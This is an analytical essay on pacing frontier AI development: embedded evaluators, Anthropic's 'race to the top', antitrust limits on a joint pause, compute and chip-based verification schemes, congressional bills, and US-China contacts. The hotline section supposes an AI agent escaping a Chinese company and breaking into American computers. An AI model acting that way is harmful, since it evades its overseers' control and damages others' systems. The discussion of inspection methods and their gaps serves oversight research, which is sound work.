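Developers already publish a great deal about their models, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Dario Amodei admitted in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside the company could find what the reports leave out.

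Admitting evaluators is risky because they may see trade secrets, slow down decisions or report incidents that embarrass the company before it sells shares. An opportunist would have more to hide from them than a conditional cooperator, so admitting them should raise rivals' trust more than a signature does. How much more depends on whether Anthropic can restrict the evaluators' access or end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

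Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, thinks this is a fatal weakness in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn about as much, Karpf expects the money to come from Anthropic's investors. If they earn much less, he expects many to hope for a job at the company they are evaluating. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He also quotes SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could withdraw any authority that METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, has over it.

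This objection is strong if evaluators are supposed to enforce rules. Enforcers need a reason to act, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, and hoping for a job at the company gives them a reason not to. The objection is weaker if evaluators only have to provide information. Evaluators who are free to speak could warn others if Anthropic dismissed them or denied them access, and rivals would learn something from that. In the earlier calculations, faster detection alone reduced the trust that players needed. But rivals benefit only if evaluators can tell them, or the public, what they find.

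Two outside non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, have already investigated Anthropic's rival OpenAI and written a detailed report on its Hugging Face incident. Investigating a known accident is easier to arrange than permanent access to a company's ordinary work. The outside auditor in the White House Accord also resembles an embedded evaluator, and Amodei presents the accord as support for similar steps across the industry. But a company could satisfy the accord with an auditor who visits occasionally and has much less access than an employee.

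Anthropic has since gone somewhat further. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including limits on how quickly AI can be used to improve itself, and wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He hopes to "formalize" these steps over time, but until the company does, rivals will find it hard to tell what would count as a breach.

### The "race to the top"

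Amodei expects other companies to follow such steps even if no one forces them, through what he calls a *race to the top*. A company adopts a responsible practice and publishes its methods, and people who care about safety choose to work there. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done this, he writes, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

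In terms of the running example, a developer that neglects safety loses good staff and customers, which lowers T. This does not require developers to trust each other. It also avoids the second-order problem, because an engineer who prefers a careful employer punishes the careless one without giving anything up. The Maghribi merchants in Greif's model had a similar reason to avoid a known cheat.

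Some of the evidence fits this theory. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But governments were also asking developers for such policies at the time, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written theirs without Anthropic's example. Amodei's account of the recruits is first-hand evidence, but he names no companies or practices, and he has an interest in believing that his strategy works.

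Companies may copy one another's exceptions as well as their safeguards. Anthropic's clause about careless rivals appeared in 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published clauses with a similar purpose within about six months, though they may have arrived at the idea independently.

The theory is also more plausible for some practices than for others. Engineers may prefer a company that tests its models carefully, and customers may pay for a product that is less likely to leak their data. But a company that deliberately develops models more slowly than its rivals offers staff and customers less of what many of them want. Amodei seems to accept this, because he says that limiting speed requires industry-wide coordination and probably government help. He also acknowledges that a safety-minded company has more influence when it leads, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He writes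 that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though outsiders cannot easily judge how much.

Karpf reads the same conduct differently. He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race when he made them. They would have the government force rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and would slow everyone down while Anthropic was ahead. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

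Both accounts could be true. A rule can help the company that proposes it as well as everyone else, and a company that benefits from a rule has a good reason to keep it. While Anthropic leads, its interest in a slower race makes its promise to accept one easier to believe. The same interest gives rivals a reason to refuse, because a rule that slows everyone equally may keep them in second or third place. The two accounts differ most in what they predict if Anthropic falls behind. If Karpf is right, Anthropic's enthusiasm for pacing should fade. If the company kept its evaluators and still accepted a slower pace when it needed to catch up, that would be much better evidence of restraint than anything it has done as the leader.

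### What a record without a comparison group can show

As with treaties, a kept promise is weak evidence that promises work, since the company might have done the same anyway. Broken and weakened promises are more informative. The eight companies that published no safety framework after Seoul, and Anthropic's rewriting of its policy, show that companies can break an unenforced promise even when it is easy to keep, and can change one that looks burdensome.

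Unenforced promises may still have some effect. The companies that did publish frameworks might have published less without the Seoul commitments, and an employee who wants to object to a dangerous decision is in a stronger position if the company has publicly promised not to make it. The promise that matters most for pacing, to slow down if others do, has not been tested, because no leading developer has yet slowed down for long in a way that its rivals could verify.

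Embedded evaluators could provide a better comparison if some developers admit them earlier than others. Researchers could then compare how long a company takes to disclose incidents before and after evaluators arrive, using companies without evaluators as a control. Counting incidents would be misleading, because a company with good evaluators will probably find more incidents.

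## Could an agreement among AI developers be lawful, checked and enforced?

So far, AI developers have mostly made promises that each can keep alone. A joint promise to slow down, backed by inspectors and penalties, would be easier for rivals to trust, but it might break American antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. Nobody has set up such an arrangement, so the evidence consists of legal argument, technical proposals and draft laws.

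### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But agreements to fix prices or limit output are usually *illegal per se*, meaning courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this category because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

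The legal risk grows as the pause becomes more credible. Rivals have more reason to trust a pause if each developer makes a firm commitment, tells the others about dangerous results, lets someone check its conduct and faces a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Price-fixing cartels have similar features because their members are also rivals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the cartel has to catch those who secretly sell more than they agreed.

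Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the court called this argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards a pause that follows a failed safety test, because an AI disaster would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company could spend years in court before it knew whether they would be. If it lost, it might have to pay three times the damage. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

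This risk discourages cooperation much as wrongful fines do. In the assurance game described earlier, where T is 2, a player should cooperate if p is at least two thirds. If joining an agreement carries an expected legal cost of 0.5, whatever the others do, the p needed rises to 0.83. If the legal cost is above 1, no level of trust is enough.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

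The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). These statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since none committed a company to a particular speed. But the suit could still discourage companies from making them, which would leave each company knowing less about what its rivals would do. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July petition as an early sign of collusion, though it was useful partly because it showed each developer that people at rival companies shared its concerns.

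### A pause triggered by a failed test

Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett the most developed proposal for a joint pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers are told, and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and look for ways to reduce it.
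5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step gives developers a reason to test honestly. If only the developer whose model failed had to stop, it would fall behind its rivals, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and might prefer an easier test. But the third step also creates most of the legal problems, because one company's failed test limits another's output.

It also makes false alarms more disruptive. Suppose five developers each test one model, and a safe model has a 5 per cent chance of failing by mistake. If all five models are safe, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one fails, and that failure could stop work at all five companies. Developers would have good reason to argue about whether their models were "similar" to the one that failed.

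Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme. The table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk of three of them and of a pause required by law.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between developers | A promise to its rivals | High, and possibly illegal per se |
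| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses | In between |
| Legal duty | An Act of Congress | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The voluntary version may still be useful. American courts do not usually find that rivals have an agreement merely because they watch and respond to one another, so developers could cooperate conditionally, as in tit for tat, if each could see what the others were doing. At present they mostly cannot, and each would have to decide on its own what counts as a pause.

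The shared auditor avoids direct promises between competitors, but Felstead thinks the contracts would still work like a joint restraint. Courts have sometimes found a single conspiracy behind separate contracts with a common partner. The auditor would also have great power over the industry, so developers would have to trust it not to reject safe models or favour one company.

### Exemption, guidance or a legal duty

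In September Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep competitors out.

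Other critics agree. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the Washington Monthly, calls the request "a ruse" and offers a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Republican senator Josh Hawley said he would never agree to an exemption, because the companies could collude to stifle competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

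The two requests can be consistent, since an exemption would let companies cooperate until Congress passed a law. But if companies received the exemption first, they would have less reason to want the law.

Antitrust experts questioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly opposed a formal exemption too. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because agencies might then make exceptions for many other social aims. The same expert preferred guidance because an exemption written by Congress could go out of date and would be harder to change. The Chamber chose the experts, so their views do not represent the whole profession, and it did not name them beside their answers.

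Most of them did want the agencies to give guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024, according to Epstein Becker & Green's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026). In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them. The FTC asked which new technologies needed guidance, giving algorithmic pricing and data sharing as examples. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) announced an extension of almost a month, to 21 May. Several comments asked for protection for cooperation on AI safety. There was no sign of new guidelines by early December.

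A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a specific plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer, counts four such options in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* and thinks they leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But neither guidelines nor a letter would stop private plaintiffs or a state from suing, and an American exemption would not apply under European law. In September the European Union's top antitrust enforcer said that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

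A legal duty to pause would solve more of the problem, because it would protect companies that obeyed from most antitrust claims and could bind those that did not want to cooperate. Felstead considers it the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near future. Congress has considered a smaller step. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

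### What inspectors could find out

Rivals cannot see one another's training runs, so an agreement about the pace of development would need inspectors with some access to each company's staff, records or computers. Each kind of access has different gaps and exposes different secrets.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Test results, research plans and what AI agents are working on | Projects that managers keep from them | Training methods and unreleased products |
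| Reports of computing power | How many chips a company has and how large its training runs are | False reports, and progress that needs little computing power | Capacity and investment plans |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether the reported chips exist and roughly how they are being used | Undeclared sites, and what a model is learning | Site security, customers' data and military work |

Computing power is the easiest of these to count, because the most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips. But it is only a rough measure of progress. If better methods halve the computing power a model needs every year, a limit that narrowly blocks a model today will allow it next year. Counting chips also does not show whether a company is using them to train a model or to serve customers.

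Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance with such an agreement in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors could then check whether the recorded training would have produced the snapshot. They would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large training run.

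A later proposal by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), combines six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistle-blowers. Independence raises the chance of catching a breach. Suppose each of three checks has a 40 per cent chance of finding one. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 per cent. If all three rely on the same company records, someone who falsifies the records could defeat them all. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies, so the proposal is not evidence that a reliable system could start soon.

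How quickly monitoring detects a breach matters as much as how much it covers. Suppose a rule makes a developer wait 60 days before using a new model to improve the next one. A report every six months might reveal a breach only after the developer had gained the full benefit. An embedded evaluator who can see what the model is doing each week could find the breach before then.

Limits based on capability also need a reliable way to measure it. Developers might choose tests on which their models look weaker, or disagree about which tests matter. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Amodei has credited OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A common measure would make it harder for developers to choose a convenient test, but it could still miss a dangerous skill that had little effect on the overall score.

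Secrecy is the greatest obstacle to an agreement between countries, as it was in arms control. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, according to the British think tank Chatham House. Inspectors could reduce the risk of leaks by reporting only whether a developer had complied. This would also ease antitrust concerns, because competitors would learn less about one another's plans. But the parties would still have to trust the inspectors and their equipment. A government might fear that a monitoring device in its data centres could also spy on them or shut them down.

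### Amodei's proposals and the bills in Congress

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would require the largest AI developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. This partly answers Karpf's worry that evaluators would try to please the companies they examine, although those companies might still pay them.

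The government could block risky models and impose civil penalties for false statements. BestHub, an industry website, reports that the penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further. Parekh lists five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models:

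- Developers would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outside testers would test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
- Every developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
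- The government could block models that reached set levels of capability without matching progress in safety and security.

The waiting period concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human help. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which it may use a new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. The company can end this experiment, and the wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

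Members of Congress have made three major proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with Amodei's principles.

| Proposal | Who would look for breaches | Who would decide | What could happen to the developer |
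|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The government or licensed testers | A block on training or release |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations set up under the law | The new regulator | A block on a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Evaluations set up under the law | The new regulator, before release | No release without approval |
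| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The new regulator | A block, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

Only Amodei's principles and the SAFE AI Act deal directly with the speed of development. The MONITOR Act could delay a release, but a developer might keep using the unreleased model to build a better one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that rate continued, the length would grow more than twentyfold before the measures took effect.

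The power to block a model's release can avoid the need for very large fines. Suppose a breach is worth $10 billion to a developer, inspectors detect half of all breaches, and the developer's τ is 0.5. A fine would have to exceed $40 billion to deter the breach, and a regulator might hesitate to impose one that large. A regulator that must approve a model before release does not need to catch and fine the developer afterwards, unless the developer releases the model illegally. But it must be willing to refuse a powerful company with an expensive product ready to sell.

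Developers have reason to doubt that a law would be enforced. In September Trump rejected calls for regulation, and his administration wants American companies to stay ahead of China. A new regulator inside the Commerce Department would answer to that administration. Chatham House also notes that regulators cannot hire enough technical staff to match the companies, and that the £100 million Britain initially gave its AI safety institute for two years is less than major developers spend in a week. A law would therefore raise τ only if the regulator had enough money, skilled staff and political support to act.

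### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry influences its rules or regulator for its own benefit. When Anthropic published its June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Timothy Noah of the New Republic says he thinks regulation is necessary but should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

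Amodei's main answer is that the rules would exempt small companies. BestHub reports that the June proposal would cover only developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on research. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly called for fewer hurdles for smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

This protects start-ups but not the companies just above the threshold. Suppose compliance costs every covered company $50 million a year. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.1 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Such a rule could help the largest companies even if nobody intended it to. A government could reduce this advantage by charging larger companies more for evaluation.

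The waiting period is harder to explain as capture. It would apply to a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would mostly restrict the leading company, which in Karpf's view is Anthropic. A company that was catching up might not have to wait.

The critics' argument is strongest against letting developers write or enforce the rules. It is weaker against the rules themselves, because Congress could adopt a speed limit that Anthropic proposed and leave the decisions to officials whom Anthropic could not choose or pay.

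### China and open models

An agreement among American developers would not bind Chinese ones, so American restraint might give China the lead. This objection is more serious the smaller the American lead is. According to Parekh, Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka, who studies language models, calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with published weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Six weeks is about half of that gap.

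American developers can therefore accept a short delay and keep their lead, but a permanent limit on them alone might eliminate it. Suppose they improve their models every six months and a new rule extends this to eight, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The Americans would lose two months with each generation, so a six-month lead would disappear in two years. Amodei's waiting period would probably have a smaller effect, because it restricts only some uses of a new model and other research could continue.

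The actual loss also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. If they learn partly from the outputs of American models, a slowdown in those models would slow them too. Amodei also wants tighter limits on advanced chip exports to China, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. But such limits could make an agreement with China less likely. Chinese leaders might suspect that the Americans wanted to slow down only while they were ahead, and would have little reason to accept a deal that kept China in second place. They might want something in return, as developing countries did when they joined the Montreal Protocol.

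Open models raise a different problem, because no inspector can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. However, the developer still needs many chips to train a frontier model, so a government could apply the same limits to it as to its rivals before publication. The agreement would not reach developers in countries that refused to apply the limits, whether their models were open or closed. The limits also wouldn't stop people from modifying models that were already public.

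The AI Futures Project once published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be better. Such rules would avoid much of the antitrust problem and let inspectors gain experience. They might also make an American offer to China more believable by showing that the United States could limit its own companies. The risk is that China would use the time to catch up instead of responding.

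### Contacts between the United States and China

In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit to the United States, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his November essay. When the two countries' leaders met again in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not promise any limits on AI development.

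A hotline can help when a mistake might set off retaliation, as it does in tit for tat. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and broke into American computers, the United States might take it for a deliberate attack. A prompt call from Beijing would make it more plausible that the escape was an accident. But a hotline is of little use for finding secret breaches of an agreement to slow down, because each government decides what to report and the other may not be able to check it.

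Chatham House, writing before the hotline, called international cooperation on AI "near impossible" for now. It argued that the United States, home to most of the largest AI companies, had no reason to restrict them by treaty when it could regulate them itself. It also pointed out that most international bodies cannot enforce their decisions, and that the United Nations usually needs consensus, which favours weak agreements.

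The hotline shows that the two governments can agree on something, but it required neither of them to slow down or admit inspectors. The argument that the United States can regulate its own companies is less convincing if China is the reason American companies refuse to slow down. In that case, the United States might want a slower race but could get one only through an agreement with China.

Chatham House expects lasting rules to emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes more politically damaging than coordinating. OpenAI's accident in July partly fits this view, since it led to public calls for restraint but no binding law. A worse accident might persuade governments to act, but they could use only the methods available at the time. If they had not tested inspection equipment or trained inspectors by then, they might announce a pause that neither side could check.
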